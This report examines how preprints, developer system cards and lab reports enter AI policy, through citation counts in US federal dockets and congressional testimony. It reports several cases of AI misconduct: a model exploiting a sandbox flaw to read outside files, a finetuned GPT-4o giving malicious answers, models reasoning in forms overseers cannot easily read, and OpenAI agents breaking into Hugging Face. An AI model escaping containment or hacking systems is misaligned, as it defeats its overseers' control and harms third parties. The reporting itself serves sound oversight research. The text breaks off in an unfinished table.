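# Preprints, lab reports and system cards as evidence in AI policy

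## What are preprints, system cards and lab reports, and what does peer review check?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence have to judge what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well their safeguards work. Much of the technical evidence comes in documents that no scientific journal has reviewed. Researchers post papers on public servers before any referee has read them. Companies publish results from their own safety tests when they release a model. Think tanks and independent evaluators (organisations outside the developer that test models) also publish reports. Legislators, regulators and their staff read these documents or hear about them secondhand, and some of the contents end up in hearings, bills and official guidance.

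Peer review is the customary test of scientific work, in which a journal or conference asks independent experts to assess a paper before accepting it. A document that has not been peer reviewed is open to an obvious objection, but the strength of that objection depends on who produced the document and what reviewers would have caught.

### Who writes the documents and who checks them

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, review by a journal or conference. Most AI preprints are on arXiv, a free server. A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies a new model and describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Lab reports are other reports that AI developers publish themselves, covering research, threats and incidents.

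| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it before release | Who can repeat its tests | Who gains from its conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Academics, company researchers or both | Colleagues, then experts whom the journal or conference picks | Anyone, if the data, code and model are available | The authors' careers; their employers and funders |
| Preprint | The same people | Colleagues; server moderators, who screen but do not review | The same | The same |
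| System card | The developer | The developer's staff; outside testers for some parts | Mostly the developer; outsiders can try the released version | The developer, which wants customers and has regulators to satisfy |
| Lab report | The developer | The developer's staff | Often nobody else, because logs and internal models stay private | The developer |
| Evaluator's report | A group such as METR or Apollo Research | Its own staff, sometimes the developer too | Anyone with the same access to the model | The evaluator, which needs funding and continued access |
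| Think-tank report | Policy researchers | Colleagues and invited readers | Anyone, where the data are public | The think tank and its funders |

The top two rows differ in only one column, and a paper can move from one to the other. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the paper on it appeared in *Nature* that September. According to CGTN's *DeepSeek's R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* (2025), this made R1 the first major large language model to go through formal peer review. An official who cited the R1 paper in March 2025 was still citing an unreviewed document, even though *Nature* later published it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of public comments on US federal AI proposals, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) likewise classified each paper by its status on the day the commenter submitted it.

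Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model, released with two levels of safeguards) runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from help with biological weapons to the model's own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. It also used outside evaluators, including METR, whose findings agreed with the company's view that the model posed little risk of automating AI research. In the card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that during a partner's tests the model had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Such admissions deserve some extra weight, since the company had a commercial reason to leave them out. But Anthropic still chose most of the tests, set the thresholds and judged the results.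 The card also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment, which is hardly independent.

A developer may test a different version of a model from the one it sells. OpenAI (2024) reported in its o1 system card that outside testers and its own dangerous-capability team had tested a near-final version, and that it judged their results to hold for the release. The US and UK government AI institutes also tested a version before launch, but OpenAI left their results out of the card. Cards can also change after release. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Two days after publishing its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it had to relabel several figures. Anyone who quotes a card therefore needs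 to give its version as well as its title.

Comparing companies is harder still. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied the benchmarks (standard tests) that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. They concluded that companies use highlighted benchmarks more for market positioning than for measurement. The study covers headline scores in press releases and blog posts, so the finding does not apply directly to safety tests, but companies have the same incentive to pick flattering measures there.

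Other company publications give readers even less to examine. In its June 2026 launch post for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. The company intended to publish the results "in the coming months". Until then, readers could compare the journal paper only with a short passage in a product announcement.

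### What reviewers do

An editor or conference chair sends a submitted paper to a few experts in the field. These reviewers check whether the method can answer the question, whether the analysis is right, whether earlier work already contains the result, and whether the data support the claims. The authors reply and usually revise the paper, and the editor or chair then decides whether to accept it. The process catches a lot of overclaiming, and authors write more carefully when they expect it.

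Reviewers work from the manuscript and rarely rerun experiments. When a paper reports a table of scores, they have to trust that someone ran the model as described and copied the scores correctly. *FLAWS* (2025), a paper on finding errors in scientific work, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many mistakes get through peer review. The researchers built an automated checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it over 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR, all of which use peer review. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a total that does not add up, and flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. People examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. If that rate held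 for all the flags, the papers would average about 3.9 real mistakes each, though this is a rough estimate because the human check covered only papers with at least one potentially serious flag. The true number could well be higher, because the checker found only 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted in copies of their own papers.

Most of the mistakes were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flagged mistake that might affect how a reader interprets or reproduces the results. The study had no comparison group of unreviewed papers, so it shows that reviewed AI papers contain errors, but not how many more there would have been without review.

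The reviewer may also be a language model. According to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), language models now review papers "at production scale", with limited evaluation of how well they do it. Papers can also be disputed after they are accepted. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* is one critic's account of a commentary that criticised the R1 study's methodological rigour and ethical governance after *Nature* had put the study on its cover. Tran and colleagues use peer review only to measure how early research enters policymaking, not as a proxy for quality, which seems safer.

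### Why AI research appears first on arXiv

Journal review can take from six months to two years, according to an estimate from earlier work cited in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025). AI researchers mostly publish at conferences instead, which review on a fixed timetable but are struggling with volume. Bianchi and colleagues note that submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Posting a preprint costs nothing, establishes who reached a result first, and lets anyone, including legislative aides and students, read the paper without a subscription. Suh and colleagues point out that companies also post preprints for visibility and recruitment.

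arXiv does apply some checks. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject look at whether a submission is in scholarly form, belongs in its category and contains original research. They do not referee it. Since October 2025 the server has also refused computer-science review articles and position papers that have not already passed peer review, a change that *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) links to a surge of AI-generated submissions. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology, as The Decoder reported. The change touches policy more than it might seem to, because a paper arguing that governments should adopt some rule is often a position paper. Authors who post unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). This sort of screening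 removes junk. It tells a reader very little about whether a careful-looking experiment is right.

### Why many risk findings never reach a journal

Many preprints later pass peer review, but findings about the dangers of a particular frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) are less likely to do so.

Part of the reason is that a company owns the model. Some of the most informative tests use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and so shows what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Anthropic tested such a version of Mythos 5.1 in a simulated influence campaign and called the result inconclusive, because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. An outside referee could question that reasoning but could not rerun the test without Anthropic's cooperation.

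Peer review can also take too long. Anthropic published the three cards described above on 7 April, 9 June and 1 September 2026. If it had sent the April card to a journal and waited eleven months, the paper would have come out in March 2027, after at least two later models had appeared and too late to inform a decision about release.

Academic evaluations show this kind of delay. In a 2026 preprint, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif measured the age of the newest model named in each medical study. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint.

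The gap between trials and preprints arose because 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued model family, against 16% of the preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than preprints did, which suggests that slow trials and slow review did not cause the gap. That comparison included only 22 trials, so it could have missed some effect of delay. Still, medical researchers could apparently close much of the gap by choosing newer models. Researchers testing the safety of one particular model don't have that option, because they can't substitute another model.

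Testing old models would be less of a problem if papers were clear about what they had tested. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 evaluations, both preprints and peer-reviewed papers, and found that only 18.4% of those with readable full texts gave the date of testing. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one then available, by 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Among the 746 scored papers that stated their test date, the gap was only 3.52 points, so the estimated lag depends a lot on how one fills in missing dates. On either estimate, a peer-reviewed finding that "AI cannot do this" may describe a cheap model from two years ago.

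Journals also can hardly print methods that would be dangerous to follow. A full account of how a model helped someone towards a biological weapon would include some of that help, and the details of a working attack on a safeguard would let readers repeat it. Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report in redacted form. Redaction can protect the public or a trade secret, and an outside reader cannot easily tell which.

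Some safety findings do pass peer review. Betley, Warncke and colleagues released one as a preprint in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* eleven months later, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers, for instance that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. By the time the article appeared, other groups had produced the same effect with bad medical and financial advice, and Betley's team had found it in GPT-4.1 and in Alibaba's Qwen models. Another safety paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in a journal in April 2026, showed that a model can pick up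 misalignment from number sequences that a misaligned model has generated, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations.

Both papers are about how models learn. Other laboratories can test their findings on other models, and the findings remain useful after a company retires a product. An assessment of whether one new model is safe to release has neither advantage, but it is often what a regulator needs.

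### How evidence enters policy, and what it does there

The most visible route into policy is testimony, which a witness gives at a hearing or files in writing. A bill may open with legislative findings, which are statements of fact that explain why the law is needed. Committee staff write analyses of the bill for the legislators who will vote on it. Agencies cite documents in their guidance, and drafters cite them in codes of practice.

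In the United States, an agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite public comments and consider them before the rule becomes final. It keeps the comments in a public file called the docket. Anyone can submit a preprint to a regulator this way. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Private briefings by companies, evaluators or advocates are the hardest route to study because they seldom leave a public record.

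A document that turns up on one of these routes may have had very little influence. Suppose a state senator already wants a law that makes developers report accidents, and an aide adds a system card to the bill's findings. The senator has cited the card but was not persuaded by it. If the card is the only support for a factual claim on which the bill depends, the bill also relies on it, and an error in the card would weaken the case for the law. A card can also persuade someone without being cited. If a colleague switches sides after a private briefing on the same card and never mentions it in public, no search of the legislative record would find its influence.

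Tran and colleagues report Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected. Love's explanation is that they were building a record that would stand up in court. A comment can still have an effect when the text stays the same, since a good comment in favour of a draft can help it survive. But a count of citations measures only what officials put on the record. Showing that officials relied on a document requires finding a claim that would lose its support if the document were wrong. Evidence that a document persuaded them is scarcer, and is usually a redrafted clause, a changed vote or an official's own account of what changed their mind.

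## How much of the research put before officials is unreviewed?

Tran and colleagues found that about two in five citations to research articles in public comments on US federal AI proposals were to preprints. Research articles made up about a fifth of everything the commenters cited.

### Counting citations in federal dockets

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of proposed rules and notices, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". From the 208 results, they manually selected 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that dealt closely with AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. Those dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, then removed duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text. That left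 2,664 fairly long and formal submissions. They report only 26 dockets for a statistical model that uses all 2,664, so the other 14 may have had no comments left after filtering.

The researchers then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, with separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. To check it, they marked up 101 comments themselves. About a fifth of the items the model extracted did not match anything the researchers had marked, and the model missed between 10% and 19% of the items they had found, depending on the type. These errors would distort the preprint share only if the model handled preprints and journal papers differently.

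Finally, the team looked up the research articles in several publication databases. In a hand check of 180 papers, they had coded the publication status correctly for 169. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. Elsewhere the paper lists 5,364 research citations, so 913 have no recorded status, presumably because the researchers could not match them to a database record. The preprint share would be 52% if all 913 were preprints and 35% if none were.

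Every type of commenter cited preprints. The raw share ran from 26.4% for trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% for civil society organisations. But a few organisations that comment often and cite heavily can raise or lower a whole group's average. Tran and colleagues found no significant difference between any two groups in a model that accounted for this and for comment length.

That doesn't show that the groups behave alike. In the model, the odds that a research citation was a preprint were about half as high for government commenters as for businesses, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 to 1.07 times the odds, so the true difference could easily be large. Tran and colleagues also mention research by Hemmerich and others, which found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not passed peer review.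 The AI data group commenters by who they were and don't record which side they took, so they can't rule out the same pattern.

Commenters cited 921 distinct preprints, and 401 of them (43.5%) were later published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Earlier research put the rate for computer science preprints as high as 66%. Tran and colleagues think the gap is probably because many of the cited preprints are recent, in which case the 43.5% should rise.

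When business commenters cited research by their own staff, 75 of the 117 citations (64.1%) were to preprints, which had no outside referee at the time. The share was 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities. The numbers are small, though, and a few companies that comment often could account for most of the 75. Tran and colleagues present the pattern as a lead for further study. Universities cited their own research far more often, and their 178 citations to their own preprints were more than twice the business total.

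### Why 41.9% is not the unreviewed share of all evidence

Most of the sources commenters cited were not research articles. The table shows Tran and colleagues' full breakdown, with shares calculated from their counts.

| What commenters cited | Citations | Share of all citations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Websites | 14,403 | 54.3% |
| – news articles | 3,497 | 13.2% |
| – university websites | 914 | 3.4% |
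| – social media | 276 | 1.0% |
| – other websites | 9,716 | 36.6% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20.2% |
| Government sources | 5,095 | 19.2% |
| Laws and other legal sources | 1,678 | 6.3% |
| Total | 26,540 | 100% |

The researchers sorted sources largely by web address. A system card on a developer's own site therefore counts as a website, while the same card on arXiv would count as a research article and a preprint. The same is true of a report by an independent evaluator or a think tank. The "other websites" category is more than five times as large as the preprint count, and Tran and colleagues did not establish how much of it is company posts, technical reports or ordinary commentary. These data therefore can't be used to count the system cards and lab reports that commenters put before regulators.

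Some evidence suggests that the number of self-published documents is large. Just over half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's material, for a total of 3,817 self-citations. More than half of these came from 38 commenters, including companies, universities, trade groups and civil society organisations. Only 792 of the self-citations appear in the tally of research articles, so most of the other 3,000 or so, which outnumber all the preprint citations, must have been links to the organisations' own web pages.

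The share of the evidence that had passed peer review is easier to estimate. Subtracting the preprints from the 4,451 classified articles leaves 2,584 citations, just under 10% of the total. The share rises to 13% if every article of unknown status had also passed review, and perhaps a little higher, since some links to websites may have led to reviewed papers. Much of the rest did not need peer review, because it included statutes, which are not peer reviewed, and government statistics, which go through other checks. Preprints and journal articles made up only a small part of the evidence that commenters gave these agencies.

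### Preprints in academic writing about AI policy

Suh and colleagues measured something that sounds similar. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for articles with the keywords "AI" and "policy", and counted how many cited at least one arXiv preprint. In the United States, 3 of 108 such articles did so in 2015 (2.8%). In 2024 it was 580 of 1,535 (37.8%). The share had been higher still in 2023, at 50.4%, and then fell because the total number of articles grew faster than the number citing arXiv. The 2024 shares for Europe and South Korea were 38.4% and 42.2%. (The paper's text puts Europe at 48.1% that year, but its own counts, 633 of 1,647, give the lower figure.)

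The American 37.8% is close to the 41.9% for federal comments, but the two have different denominators. Suh and colleagues counted articles, so an article with 80 references counts in full towards their percentage even if only one is to arXiv. Tran and colleagues counted citations, and would have recorded the same 80 references in a federal comment as one preprint and 79 other citations. The articles in the Suh data are also by scholars for other scholars, and officials may never have opened most of them.

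Tran and colleagues blur this difference. They compare their result with a related paper by Suh and Byrne, which they describe as finding that preprint citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, and they call the two rates nearly identical. But the Suh studies are about academic articles on AI policy, and Suh and colleagues say they did not focus on official policy documents. Anyone who repeats the comparison will be telling officials that 40% of the citations in government papers are to preprints, which neither team measured. The paper by Tran and colleagues is itself a preprint, and a referee might catch the error before it appears in a journal. The Suh figures show that experts on AI policy now routinely cite preprints in their reviewed work, so they probably also cite them when writing to regulators.

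### Congress and the think tanks

Preprints made up a much smaller share of the research cited in older records from Congress. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (*Science*, April 2025), linked a database of policy documents to one of scientific publications. The policy documents included 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Preprints were 1.4% of the papers cited only by Democratic-led committees and 1.8% of those cited only by Republican-led committees. The highest figure was 3.4%, for right-leaning think tanks.

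These documents span every subject Congress deals with and end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In many of these fields, researchers seldom posted preprints for most of that period. The publications database may also list as published some papers that were still preprints when a witness cited them. So the figures can't show how many AI preprints reach Congress now. But they suggest that a share like 41.9% would have been very unusual in most other areas of policy, and that an official who came to AI from health or tax would see far more unreviewed research than before.

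Furnas and colleagues' main finding is that the two parties cite the same papers less often than chance would predict. Both parties cited only 5% to 6% of the papers in the study, partly because most papers were cited only once. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the party labels while keeping each paper's and each party's number of citations the same, and found that chance alone would produce an overlap of 12% to 13%. Among papers cited at least twice in congressional documents, 31.1% were cited by both parties, compared with the 58.7% expected by chance.

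Different agendas explain only part of the gap, because it persisted when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, both about the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute cited several papers on who gains and loses income, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited almost nothing but papers on jobs. Of the 62 papers cited in the pair, one appeared in both documents.

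The researchers assigned each committee document to the party that controlled the committee, but hearing records include written statements from witnesses, some of whom the minority party invited. Some "Republican" citations therefore probably came from Democrats' witnesses, and some "Democratic" citations from Republicans' witnesses. This mixing tends to shrink the measured gap between the parties, so the true gap may be wider.

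A follow-up by Furnas and Wang (2026), *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, pooled the committees and think tanks and found that 6.70% of papers were cited by both sides, against 14.08% expected by chance. Economics reached roughly half its expected rate. Computer science, the field closest to AI, reached 20% to 25% of its expected rate, about the same as the humanities.

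The papers that both parties cited were older and less likely to be preprints, even when Furnas and Wang compared them with papers on nearly the same topic that only one party had cited. Furnas and Wang suggest that both parties take up a finding once evidence for it has accumulated. If that is right, a preprint posted a month before a hearing is unlikely to be taken up by both, however sound it is. Peer review might not change that, because the shared papers were also more prominent in their fields. According to Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, nearly 70% of them were among the 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with about 55% of the papers that one party cited. Age, prominence and peer review tend to go together, and a correlational study can't separate their effects.

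### From a citation to a decision

Research can also reach officials secondhand. *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the routes by which AI policy documents cite research articles into four types, and distinguishes direct from indirect influence. If an agency's guidance cites a think-tank report that takes its central number from a preprint, the guidance depends on the preprint, but a count of its references would miss it. A reader may miss it too, especially if the report doesn't give a source for the number. Any direct count of preprints therefore underestimates how much policy writing relies on them, and nobody has measured by how much for the federal dockets.

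These counts also don't show whether a citation changed a decision. Commenters might have cited a paper to support a claim, to attack the paper or simply to look well read, and Tran and colleagues did not examine their reasons. In Northwestern University's account of the follow-up, Furnas said he wanted to look next at "how the science itself is employed rather than just what gets cited". For AI, there is often no final rule to compare with the comments, because many of the proposals and requests for information that drew them have not led to a regulation.

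## What evidence have witnesses brought to the US Congress?

Testimony to Congress is easier to examine than a docket of comments because a witness makes only a handful of factual claims, and a reader can look at the support for each one. In several prominent testimonies about AI risk, witnesses relied on a company's unpublished research, their own experience, or a finding whose source they didn't name.

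### Who testifies

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, whom Leach describes as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, gave 15 hours of testimony.

Of the 21 witnesses Leach lists, eight worked for technology companies at the time, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Another five were former employees, or academics or researchers with industry ties. The other eight were three media executives, three academics, New Hampshire's secretary of state and a university policy adviser. The industry share is 38% counting only current company staff and 62% including everyone with a past or partial connection. (Leach's text also gives a figure of ten out of sixteen, which doesn't match the list.) The higher figure puts critics in the same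 group as their former employers. William Saunders, for instance, had resigned from OpenAI and came to complain about it.

Leach's more useful observation is that claims can lose their caveats when senators repeat them. At the first hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, included both in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses", though he may have meant future uses. Leach picked out passages by theme and didn't count how often senators dropped a qualification, so the study doesn't show how common this is. Company witnesses weren't the only ones to make claims that were hard to check. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, and Leach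 notes that Russell didn't explain the figure at the hearing.

The panel was quite different on 30 September 2026, when a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) names the five witnesses: Chris Painter, president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm. No frontier developer was on the panel. Senator Josh Hawley, the chairman, said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing.

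One hearing is not enough to show a trend, especially when it concerns an accident at a particular company. Hawley had also announced a bill on AI companies' liability the day before, so the hearing may have served to build support for it.

Much of the evidence still depended on developers. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. METR had investigated on OpenAI's premises, under terms set by OpenAI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that METR got six days there and could look into only one of several incidents. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) reported that Claude now led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up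 from under 1% in February, and linked to Anthropic's own page as the source. Independent witnesses can select and criticise company figures, but often cannot produce their own.

Independent witnesses also have their own interests. Hobbhahn recommended that Congress require outside evaluators to work inside companies during model development, which is the kind of work Apollo does. The recommendation may well be right, but a senator should know about the connection.

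Answers to senators' questions are even harder to trace. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," explaining that researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in something other than ordinary English the year before. A senator couldn't tell from Liu's account of the exchange who had done the research, how often the model did this, or whether any referee had read the paper. The witnesses were under oath, which gave them a strong reason not to lie but couldn't catch an honest mistake in an experiment.

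### What witnesses cite

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), by Anthropic's chief executive, contained nine links. Six led to Anthropic's website. The others led to an open statement on AI risk, a sign-on letter about research funding and earlier Senate testimony by the head of RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. None led to a journal article or to the biology study behind his main warning.

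Counting by link is a little unfair to Amodei, because five of the six Anthropic pages described research papers, one of which had just appeared in a peer-reviewed conference volume. A reader would have had to look up each paper to find out whether anyone had reviewed it.

The main statement in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) has no references. Saunders attached an open letter by current and former AI company employees with nine references, but these support general statements that companies, governments and experts have acknowledged the dangers of AI.

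The table sets some of the main factual claims by Amodei, Saunders and three of the 2026 witnesses beside the support for them.

| Witness | Claim | Support | Type of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI could supply some of the hard steps in misusing biology | A six-month study, summarised briefly | Unpublished company research |
| Saunders, September 2024 | OpenAI's new model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | None given; the wording is close to OpenAI's system card | Company document, uncited |
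| Saunders, September 2024 | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's best models | He had worked there | Eyewitness account |
| Painter, September 2026 | About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in | METR's investigation at OpenAI | Evaluator's findings, with access set by the company |
| Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic's website, linked in his post about the testimony | Company document |
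| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI has about an even chance of doing the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 | His own judgement | Forecast |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic spend around half their computing power on AI research and development | "Recent estimates" | Unnamed in the spoken statement |

Peer-reviewed research directly supports none of these claims, and for some of them it hardly could. Congress can check Saunders's claim that he saw a security hole at OpenAI by questioning him, the company and other engineers, and it can compel them to answer. It can compare a forecast with the forecaster's record. Researchers can, however, test the claims about biology with an experiment.

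### A study that senators could not read

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023. He said that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent the previous six months studying whether language models could help someone misuse biology. Some of the steps require expertise that people can't get from Google or textbooks, and the researchers found that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would be able to fill in all of them, unless developers put safeguards in place.

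He gave these results at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a private briefing. He didn't say how many experts had taken part, how they had scored the model's answers or how often the answers were wrong. He also didn't mention a comparison group working without AI, the obvious way to test whether the model added anything to an internet search. According to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic had hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to spend more than 150 hours probing Claude for harmful biological information. Anthropic declined to tell Semafor more about the findings.

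Anthropic had good reason to keep the questions and answers secret, but it could probably have published the number of testers, the scoring method and the error rate without helping anyone make a weapon. Private briefings are only a partial substitute, because they give a senator more information but usually include no outside expert who has read the study and can point out its weaknesses. Amodei added that the officials and research institutes already briefed had all found the results disquieting, but their reaction is weak evidence that the study was sound.

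There are still reasons to take the warning seriously. Amodei was describing a danger in his own company's product, and he asked for compulsory safety tests that he said might slow AI development substantially. He also told senators that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", which suggests he was not trying to oversell his evidence. However, he also warned about criminals repurposing open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's, and a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one.

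*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI* shows that Amodei concentrated on the warning in his spoken remarks, and Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) made it the main story of the hearing. It is hard to say whether the study changed any senator's mind, and the head of RAND had already raised similar concerns with the Senate in March.

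### A system card without its limits

Saunders testified to the same subcommittee on 17 September 2024, five days after OpenAI published the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini. He told senators that OpenAI's new system was the first "to show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

The second half of that sentence closely follows the summary in OpenAI's *o1 system card*. OpenAI found that the models could help experts with this kind of planning, and rated the risk as medium. Saunders left out two qualifications in the card: the risk was limited because such experts already knew a great deal, and the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes laboratory skills that a model can't replace. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model with a medium rating.

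The words "the first system" aren't in OpenAI's summary either, and they are hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony to the subcommittee fourteen months earlier that the AI of 2023 was already showing the first signs of this risk. Saunders's claim would have been better supported if he had said that OpenAI rated its previous flagship, GPT-4o, as low risk in this category.

Saunders also left out a condition when he told senators that the new system had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. OpenAI had reported in its launch post that a specially trained version scored around the middle of the field under the contest's normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, and passed the gold-medal threshold only when allowed 10,000.

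Neither omission disproves Saunders' larger argument that companies in a hurry could miss dangerous capabilities, and that outsiders should therefore test models before and after release. OpenAI itself had called the planning ability a possible "leading indicator of future developments". But a senator who heard only the testimony would have thought the model was more dangerous than OpenAI had reported.

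A reference would have helped a lot, because the two limits Saunders left out come right after the finding in the card's summary, and an aide with the document open could have found them in a minute. Peer review would have made little difference, since Saunders could have left out the same limits if the finding had come from a journal article.

The aide would then have had to decide how far to trust the limits. OpenAI had graded the models' answers to long written questions, compared them with experts' answers and asked experts to probe the models. It reported no trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, so its conclusion about non-experts rested on reasoning about what the work involves. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critic's blog post written about a month later, argues that a test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly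 fails it (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). If a model does fairly well on written questions, that doesn't show that it is safe or that it would be much use in a laboratory.

### Testing the biological warning

Public evidence on the question was thin when Amodei testified. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, a preprint that Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues posted in June 2023, described a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and offered advice on obtaining them. No comparison group tried the same thing with a search engine, and the students didn't test whether the advice would work. The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject,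 but it couldn't show how much they helped.

In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) went through every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that the blogger read as calling for a ban on powerful open-source models. 1a3orn concluded that the strongest evidence was Anthropic's statements, which rested on data that nobody outside the company could see, and that the rest came down to a single experiment with no control group. The blogger said the long list of references gave "an illusion of evidence".

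This seems a largely fair description of the evidence in 2023, though "nobody outside" goes a bit far, since Anthropic had used outside experts and briefed officials. One reader agreed in a comment that the experiments were biased and some of the claims sloppy, but thought 1a3orn had understated the case for risk. That is also reasonable. An experiment without a control group gives weak evidence of a danger and no evidence against it. Even a good experiment on 2023 models would not show what 2026 models could do.

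Researchers then began to run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without AI help. RAND and OpenAI each published one in January 2024. Anthropic reported another in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Two more appeared as preprints in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The second was a laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. In all five studies, the comparison group had the internet but no AI model.

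| Study | Who took part | What they did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
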